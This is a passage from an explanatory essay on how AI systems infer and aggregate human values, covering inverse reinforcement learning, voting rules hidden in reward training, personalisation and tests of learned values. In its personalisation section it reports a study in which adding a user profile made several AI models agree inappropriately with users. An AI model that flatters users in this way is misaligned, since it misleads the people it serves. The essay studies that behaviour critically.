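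How much an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends on how that person learns. A "no-regret" learner chooses so that their average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can identify this person's best option by predicting that it is the one they chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how good the other options are. For example, if a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, an observer can learn little from the record about whether they prefer comedies or westerns.

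The other type of learner gradually forms accurate estimates of how good each option is, but keeps choosing noisily according to the softmax rule. Suppose this viewer settles into watching 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns in every 100 films. With a noise level of 1, thrillers are worth 0.7 points more than comedies (the logarithm of 60/30) and 1.8 more than westerns. Early experiments distort these shares, but less and less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that simple averages like these recover the rewards, up to a constant that the observer has to fix.

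These results are mathematical and were not tested on real people. Their practical value is as a warning about records of someone who has stopped exploring. Such a record may look ideal because the person is consistent and experienced, but it contains little information about their second choice.

### People who look only a few steps ahead

Standard IRL assumes that people take all future rewards into account. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with limited foresight that varies with the situation. Their system learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the rest. The system then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

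They tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road with traffic within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane motorway. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training, and measured how often each method's top prediction matched what people did there:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
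| The same limited foresight in every situation | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Assuming that people have limited foresight clearly improved prediction. In the crossing task, most of the gain came from the limit itself, while in the overtaking task more came from letting the limit vary.

But the best predictor in the crossing task, and one of the two best in the overtaking task, had no reward function. The other top predictor in overtaking was a simple rule based on the time left before a collision, and both scored 79.4 per cent. Accuracy therefore does not measure how well a system understands what people value, since the most accurate systems represented no values.

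The reward functions changed much less than the predictions. Those learned with limited and unlimited foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Rerunning the same method from a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, so much of the difference between the methods could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan, which does not show whether the reward functions learned with limited foresight are closer to what the participants wanted.

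In the crossing task, the learned reward favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten kinds of situation that the researchers compared, although participants more often stood still in six of them. This is encouraging because it fits people who want to cross but wait because a car is coming. A model that only copied their habits would have favoured standing still in those six situations.

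The case would be stronger with independent evidence that the system had measured foresight correctly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared their estimates with questionnaires and found modest links with anxiety and impulsiveness, but the link with impulsiveness was positive in one task and negative in the other. They suggest checking whether the estimated foresight shrinks when people are under time pressure, which would be a much better test.

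A good prediction score can also hide an error about what someone is working towards. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model that attributes her revision to enjoyment predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly identifies the exam as her goal, but wrongly predicts that she will take five evenings off, is right on 95. The first model scores higher but, unlike the second, would recommend that she carry on revising after the exam.

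### Keeping every answer that fits

If the data can't single out one reward function, a system can keep all the plausible ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. The designer sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the method can work even if nobody is close to perfect.

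The commuter's two periods can stand in for two imperfect people. Suppose the designer assumes that the driver's choices cost them no more than 1 minute a day on average, counting quiet at whatever it is worth to them. If quiet were worth 12 minutes, taking the main road on 27 days in 100 before the roadworks would have cost the driver 0.27 × (12 − 5), or about 1.9 minutes a day, so the method rejects 12. Checking every value in this way gives these ranges:

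| Most that the driver could lose per day | What quiet could be worth |
|---|---|
| Half a minute | No value fits |
| 1 minute | 6.3 to 8.7 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 to 12.4 minutes |

The method needs no softmax rule, and the first row shows that it can expose a limit that is too strict, but it can't expose every bad limit. If the driver does overestimate the main road, so that quiet is worth 2.5 minutes, then the driver loses slightly more than 2 minutes a day through the mistake during the roadworks, and both ranges in the table exclude the true value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' guarantees likewise assume that the stated limits are loose enough. The set can also contain useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, so the designer needs a further rule for choosing from the set.

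### A sensitivity check

A designer can get much of this benefit with less mathematics by fitting the same data under several behavioural models and comparing the conclusions. The models should represent mistakes that people plausibly make in that setting, and the designer should list them before seeing the results, to avoid keeping only those that agree. For the commuter, the check might look like this:

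| Behavioural model | What quiet is worth |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, noise level 1 | 7.5 minutes |
| Correct beliefs, noise level 2 | 7.5 minutes |
| Took 20 days to notice the roadworks | 6.8 minutes |
| Takes the quiet road out of habit on 20 days in 100 | 6.1 minutes |
| Takes the main road out of habit on 20 days in 100 | 8.9 minutes |
| Overestimates the main road by 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

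The third row covers the case where 15 of the 27 quiet days during the roadworks came in the first 20 days, when the driver still expected a 5-minute difference. The designer leaves out those 20 days and fits the rest. For the two habit rows, the designer removes 20 automatic trips from each period and fits the other 80.

The designer should report the individual estimates and what the app can recommend under all of the models. Here, under every model, the quiet road is better if it takes less than 2.5 minutes longer than the main road, and the main road is better if the difference is more than 8.9 minutes. Between these figures the recommendation depends on the model, so the app should show both times and let the driver choose. The designer should not average the rows or count how many agree, because adding more versions of the same model could change either result.

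The assumption most worth testing is the one in the table's last row, about what the driver believes about the main road. The estimates run from 2.5 to 8.9 minutes with that row and from 6.1 to 8.9 without it, so more than half of the full range comes from that assumption. If the app shows the actual times and the driver still takes the quiet road about as often as before, the designer can drop that row and recommend the quiet road for delays of up to 6 minutes.

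The table omits drivers who prefer the worse road because the designer assumed that none exist. The report should state that assumption, although few readers will dispute it. More seriously, the check covers only the explanations that somebody thought of. If the driver really takes the quiet road for its bakery, the app will keep recommending that road after the bakery closes. The designer should therefore also ask the driver why they go that way.

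## Combining the values of people who disagree

The care company's robot can speak medication reminders aloud or show them on its screen. Of 100 clients, 60 mildly prefer speech because it saves them getting up to look. The other 40 often have visitors, and strongly prefer the screen because they don't want anyone to hear what they take. Suppose for now that the company could score these preferences on a common scale:

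| Clients | Value of speech | Value of screen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who mildly prefer speech | 1 | 0 |
| 40 who strongly prefer the screen | 0 | 5 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The average favours the screen. But a company would usually know only which option each client chose, and 60 of the 100 clients chose speech. If it fits one Bradley-Terry reward model to all the choices, the reward for speech will be higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so the robot will speak.

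By fitting a single reward function to everyone's choices, the company counted how many people preferred each option and ignored how strongly they felt, though nobody there had decided to do this.

### The voting rule inside pooled training

With two options, pooled training amounts to majority voting. With more, it amounts to a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. This voting method takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 18th-century France. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win if random people compared it with random alternatives. At the best fit, the model's predictions reproduce that share:

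Borda count of A = average over every alternative B of exp(R(A))/[exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The right-hand side rises with A's reward, so the option that wins more comparisons gets the higher reward. The proof assumes plenty of data and a model that can give each option any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so training favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. That isn't obviously wrong, since nobody puts red last and two people put blue last. But the result is fragile:

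| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Red wins with 7, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2 |
| The designers leave green out | Blue beats red by 3 to 2 |
| The designers keep only the majority's choice for each pair | Blue wins two contests, red one and green none |
| Blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red | Blue wins with 6, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4 |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice, which may look like routine data cleaning. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about the incentive in the last row, which matters most when the people giving feedback have a stake in the outcome.

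The effect of leaving green out is harder to avoid because designers always have to choose which answers people compare. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), raising a middling answer's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 per cent is enough to reverse the ranking of the other two. Language models also produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the rewards in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

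Switching to another voting rule won't remove every problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the group's choice between two options shouldn't depend on how people rank a third. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the theorem's main lesson, that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgment, applies to reward models even though the theorem itself doesn't transfer exactly.

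Real reward models can also break rules that a Borda count obeys. They score answers by shared features, so a change that improves the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that a reward computed as a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second. The proofs do not show that this happens often.

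### Comparing how strongly people feel

The company can't learn from choices alone that the screen is worth 5 to some clients, because a client who multiplied all their scores by ten would still prefer the same options.

If people choose noisily, their choices may partly reveal how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry rule, so people who care more choose more consistently. With a noise level of 1, the 60 clients with a mild preference would choose speech only 73 per cent of the time, while the other 40 would choose the screen more than 99 per cent of the time. The screen would then win 56 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled model would favour it by about 0.24. The opposite result at the start of this section depends on clients always choosing what they prefer, which Siththaranjan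 and colleagues also assume.

The noise doesn't make pooled choices a reliable guide to the average, though, because very different groups can produce the same record:

| Clients | How often the screen wins | What the average favours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prefer speech by 1, and 40 prefer the screen by 5 | 56% | The screen, by 1.4 |
| 60 prefer the screen by 2.5, and 40 prefer speech by 5 | 56% | Speech, by 0.5 |

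Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this ambiguity can lower people's average score. Suppose everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1, and a person with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3 per cent of the time. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average. When people choose very consistently, the worst case for standard reward training is at least twice as bad as the worst case for the best method. Typical losses may be much smaller.

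If half of the clients choose speech, they may all be indifferent, or they may be split between two passionate camps. Asking each person more than one question helps to tell these cases apart, because indifferent people will contradict themselves much more often than passionate people. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people a population contains.

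But this still assumes that consistency means the same thing in everyone. A decisive client with a mild preference can look just like a hesitant client with a strong one, as with the commuter whose noise level the designer had to choose. Any average across people therefore needs an assumption that their behaviour can't supply:

| Assumption | Result for the reminders | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
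| Everyone's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0 | Speech wins by 0.6 to 0.4 | People with mild preferences |
| Everyone is equally noisy | The screen wins | People who choose consistently |
| A pound is worth the same to everyone | It depends on what clients would pay | People with more money |

*Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) points out that a Borda count doesn't avoid the problem of comparing preferences between people, because it treats a step up one person's ranking as equal to a step up anyone else's.

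The company could instead find out what happens to clients under each option, then argue openly that having a neighbour learn of your illness is worse than having to get up. Some clients may reject this moral judgment, but they can at least respond to it.

### When people agree only on the word

People sometimes seem to agree because they use the same word. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what the 1,500 participants in the PRISM project wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. The question asked for two to five sentences about the traits they wanted, the content they didn't want, and any differences between contexts.

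One researcher coded all the answers against a list of about 50 values, marking whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them.

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49 per cent of people. No other value reached a quarter. Some values divided those who mentioned them:

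| Value | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Nobody rejected truthfulness, but people who explained what they meant by it wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted expert consensus, reliable sources or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted unpopular facts, or facts they thought political correctness suppresses.

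Suppose two people compare two answers about a disputed diet. One answer gives the consensus of nutritionists, and the other gives every view equal weight. Both people want the truth, but they choose different answers. If the sample splits evenly, the reward model will score the answers equally, just as it would if nobody cared about the difference.

The study is good evidence that such disagreements exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. Most people who asked for truthfulness used words like "accurate" or "factual", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many held each of the more detailed views. The answers averaged 40 words, so the 51 per cent who didn't ask for truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The two human coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

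People also set conditions that a choice between two answers can't express, such as wanting a model never to sound human unless asked. Their choices didn't always serve their stated values. The researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models. Twelve included factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained errors. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes.

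Designers can find some of this disagreement by keeping each person's answers separate and asking for reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite an analysis of two preference datasets in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. People disagreed about more than 30 per cent of the examples, and plain mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public datasets often contain only one label for each example, either from one person or combined from several people's answers.

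### One model for everyone

A single shared model treats everybody alike, and outsiders can test it once for everyone. If there has to be a single model, Shirali and colleagues favour aiming for the average reward across people, because other weighted sums would count some people more than others. But they prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine that average.

Averaging people's preferences without counting how strongly they feel can harm people with unusual needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a moment but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college. Counting strength of feeling would avoid this, but it could also let a small group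 with extreme views control decisions.

Pooled training can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but training narrowly favours medium. Halpern and colleagues note that such a compromise can be a strength, because a Borda count gives low scores to answers that many people strongly oppose. This argument applies better to a public information service than to an assistant that could ask each user how much they want to read.

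### A model for each person

Gârbacea argues that assistants should learn what each user wants, because an average user may not exist. A model that adapts its tone and level of detail can serve people with minority tastes better without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as writing a headline as a particular author would. Developers can add a small set of adjustments to a shared model, or give it a description of the user, instead of training a whole model for each person.

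Such a description can also make a model more likely to flatter the user. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages that invited an AI model to agree when it should have corrected or qualified what the user said. They sent these to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user. Adding the profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the user and the message.

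The messages were designed to elicit flattery, so the 7 points don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The variation between models is encouraging because it suggests that personalisation needn't cause much flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that most models agreed more with users when given a stored profile of them, and recommends designing personalisation to do more than mirror people's views.

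Pooled human feedback seems to be a weaker cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. Even in the dataset with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 36 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25 per cent. Much of the difference came from cases where the user deserved agreement.

Gârbacea also acknowledges that a detailed profile reveals private facts and could help a company manipulate the user, and that a system that always satisfies someone's present tastes may stop them from developing new ones. Shared models have a related fault. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question by nearly 70 per cent.

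Personalisation also doesn't help when a user wants something that harms someone else. Gârbacea would let people adjust style freely, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy, safety and protection of third parties the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but people disagree about where to draw the lines. Some PRISM participants wanted guardrails to prevent harm, while others called them censorship. Personalisation reduces the number of questions people must settle together, but the most contentious ones remain.

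### A model of the spread of views

A model can estimate the range of scores that different people would give an answer, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied.

They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when a prompt was designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving:

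| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score per answer | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using a very low estimate | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, which penalised answers that were helpful but dangerous. Estimating the range didn't help by itself. Caution made sense because one of the two standards was about safety. The same method wouldn't settle the choice between speech and screen, since each has clients who value it at 0.

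Such a model is mainly useful for showing designers where people disagree, so that the company knows which questions to take back to its clients. It can't explain why people disagree, and somebody still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

### Deliberating over shared rules

Discussion can change what people want and produce new options. When the 60 clients hear why the others dislike spoken reminders, some may decide that getting up is a minor inconvenience. Somebody may suggest that the robot chime and then show the reminder on its screen, an option that no method of combining votes on speech and screen could have produced.

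In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the assumption that serving a society means satisfying its combined preferences. They would use agreed norms instead, and deliberation is one way to find them. AI may make deliberation easier. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by drafting statements from the members' written views.

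Deliberation is slow, and confident speakers can dominate it. It also gives power to whoever chooses the participants and writes the summaries, including an AI mediator. If the group can't agree, it will need a voting rule. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding decision but publish the dissenting opinions. If the decision later caused trouble, a company that did this would have a record of who objected and why.

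### Private choices and rules that bind others

The right approach depends largely on whom the result affects. If each client has their own robot, the company doesn't need to combine their views on reminders. It can ask each client, and use a shared model only to set the default for those who haven't answered. When several residents share a robot, one person's setting affects the others, so they need a common rule.

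| Decision | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| How a client's own robot gives reminders | The client chooses, and can change the setting |
| How a robot gives reminders in a shared lounge | The residents discuss it, vote if necessary and record objections |
| Whether a robot may film visitors | A shared rule that clients can't override, made with visitors represented |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | The same facts for everyone, in wording that suits each client |

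Some decisions that seem private also affect other people. A client who wants the robot to phone her daughter after every fall is also deciding how often her daughter will be woken at night, so the company should ask the daughter too.

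## Testing learned values before use

Suppose the care company now has a system that decides, for each client, whether the robot should phone a relative after a fall. Before any robot acts on those decisions, the company can run five kinds of test:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people the same thing twice | They have a fairly settled view | Whether they understood the question as the designers did |
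| Predict people and situations kept out of training | The system learned something that carries over | Whether it learned a value |
| Separate the value from whatever usually comes with it | Which of the two the system follows | Anything else that nobody thought to separate |
| Compare reward functions, or question the system near its limits | How far apart two sets of values are | Whether either one is the person's |
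| Ask people whether they endorse the result | They accept the description they read | Situations that the description omits |

The order matters because a later test means little if an earlier one fails. For example, nobody can predict a client's answer well if the client gives a different one each week.

### Is there a stable answer to learn?

Training on human ratings usually takes for granted that the raters have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, or put an opinion together from whatever the wording brings to mind. The paper proposes four checks, which would look like this for the care company:

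1. **Time.** Does a client give the same answer a few weeks later?
2. **Framing.** Does she answer "phone my son" and "let my son know" in the same way?
3. **Order.** Does her answer change if a question about privacy comes first?
4. **Related items.** Do her answers about falls fit her answers about missed medication, if both turn on who should be told?

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM, a collection of 1,500 people's opinions about AI models. They found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply to the same message scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In 25 cases, the researchers judged there was nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, people had real considerations to weigh but seemed to weigh them differently each time. For example, one person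 scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

These examples may overstate the problem. PRISM participants often scored several models' replies side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably score higher when the other replies were worse. It's also unclear how common such conflicts are. The paper's main table counts 20 per cent of near-identical pairs in PRISM as inconsistent, while an appendix that includes many more pairs gives 55 per cent.

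The framing check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI model were. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests meant the same thing, but in 17 per cent of cases a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24 per cent of cases for the reactor pair and 5 per cent for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Some raters may not have understood the reactor requests, in which case wording them more plainly would help more than finding better raters.

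Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistency affects the verdicts. They compared how much each person's scores varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied overall. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points.

The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of raters, who scored requests as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by only half that, 6.6 points. To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't show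 how these counts produce 18.6 per cent, or how many verdicts would have changed with a random half.

The direction of the shift still matters, because removing inconsistent raters makes the verdicts stricter. The measure also penalises people who distinguish a mild request from a serious one on the same theme, since their scores vary more. A company that filtered them out would lose some of its more careful raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

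A cheaper step is to repeat some questions to see whether people's answers change. One proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and to collect 15 to 20 repeats per person. In its example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The care company could then look for questions that get inconsistent answers, as well as people who give them. If half of its clients change their minds about phoning relatives, the robot should ask them at the time instead of relying on what it learned.

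All four checks miss differences in how people interpret a value when each person is consistent. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who always takes it to mean "comforting" would both pass.

### Predicting people and situations kept out of training

Designers usually test a system on held-out data, which they keep back from training. The choice of held-out data determines what the score measures. If the care company holds back every tenth day, the system will have seen the same clients doing much the same things the day before and the day after. Holding back all the records of 100 clients tests whether the system can handle new people. To test how it handles new situations, the company could hold back all records from after a client came home from hospital.

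People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, which limits how accurately any model can be expected to predict their answers. Researchers therefore often compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time and a model matches 68 per cent of their answers, its score is 68/80, or 0.85.

The best-known use of this ratio is a study of simulated people, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. The first version of the study reported a ratio of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes.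 The current version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds simulations that also draw on people's other survey answers. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers after two weeks.

| Method | Answers matched | Ratio to people's own consistency | Share of the possible gain over the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
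| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

A ratio of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that uses no information about individuals already reaches 0.75. The last column, calculated from the published figures, measures progress from always guessing the most common answer to matching people's own consistency, so it shows much better how much a system has learned about individuals. By this measure, the interviews improved predictions a great deal, while age, gender, race and similar facts improved them almost not at all.

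People's own consistency slightly understates how accurately a system could predict their answers. Suppose each client has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time, through haste or misreading. Two of her answers will agree about 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a system that knew her settled view would match 89 per cent of them. A system that matches 68 per cent therefore scores 0.76 against that limit (68/89), rather than 0.85 against her own consistency (68/80).

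A similar rule applies to correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's judgments of images, uses the standard result that the correlation between an observed score and the true score is the square root of the observed score's reliability. In Park and colleagues' study, people's answers on graded scales had a correlation of 0.76 with their answers two weeks later, so the highest correlation to expect between a simulation and their answers is about 0.87. The best simulation reached 0.64.

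Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The survey is therefore a fair test of whether a model can use what people say about themselves, but a weaker test of whether it can predict their answers on a subject they never mentioned.

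The simulations did worst when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, in which they made decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation built from interview and survey was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and using participants' own earlier choices was off by 0.21. Two hours of conversation gave the model no advantage over guessing the average when predicting how generous a person would be, even though it helped greatly in predicting the same person's opinions. A company whose robot will act on what clients would choose shouldn't assume that a model that predicts survey answers well will also predict choices well.

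Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test on new situations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations, or "digital twins", from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here means one minus the average error as a share of the scale.

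| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar age and background who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly predicts which of them feels less in control. The care company could use such predictions to decide which clients to talk to first, but not to make decisions for them.

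The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether rich data lets a model capture an individual. The answers from Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. In the current version of Park and colleagues' paper, the best simulation matched the real person 73 per cent of the time, and a generic simulation did so 64 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which probably explains some of the difference. But Peng and colleagues also tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1, their main model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall. New kinds of question are probably harder than a familiar survey, and a robot in someone's home will face many of them.

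*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, also found that a low average error alone doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. Most of the models' predictions stayed close to the population average. The company can easily check for this by giving the system another client's records and seeing whether its predictions get worse. If they barely change, the system has learned what clients are like in general.

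### Did the system learn the value or something that came with it?

A system can pass every predictive test and still follow the wrong feature if that feature always appears with the right one. The assistant that observed a patient choosing family doctors who explained things well had this problem. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested for it by pairing a value with a surface feature in the examples and then separating them.

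In one scenario, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts. In every example, the user prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and always works in the same way. The model must then choose between a tool that avoids harm but never adapts and one that corrects errors and adapts. It should pick the first if it has learned that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it has learned that the user likes adaptive software.

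The values came from two established lists and included justice, keeping promises, tradition and security. People had rated the 20 surface features, such as formal or informal address, as shallow, widely applicable and roughly neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues made 400 combinations of values, features and settings. They tested each model on every combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples, asking ten questions each time, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. The score is the share of answers that follow the value, so guessing would score 0.5.

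All nine models scored below that, with an average of 0.30:

| Model | Told to reason step by step | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
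| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Going from 5 examples to 40 made practically no difference. This is unsurprising because the extra examples contained the same coincidence.

The newest of these models date from April 2025, several generations ago. Nobody appears to have published results for current models, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's systems would do. The dataset is public, so anyone planning to rely on such a system should rerun the test.

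There is also a serious objection to calling a low score a failure. The examples fit both the value and the surface preference perfectly, so they don't establish that the value is the right answer. Some people do choose software because it adapts to them. A score of 0.30 shows which reading a model tends to produce when the examples support both, and favouring the surface preference isn't obviously unreasonable.

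Ashkinaze and colleagues accept part of this. They describe the perfect coincidence as a deliberate worst case, agree that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. Their best reply is the last column of the table, where the instructions made clear what to follow and the average rose only to 0.33. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from a series of choices.

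That reply is fairly convincing evidence of a weakness in those models, but a human comparison would make it stronger. When Ashkinaze and colleagues ran checks with people, participants predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred. They didn't have to infer it from the examples, so people might find the models' task hard too. The models also had to answer "Option A" or "Option B", whereas a good assistant with this evidence would say that it couldn't tell, and ask the user.

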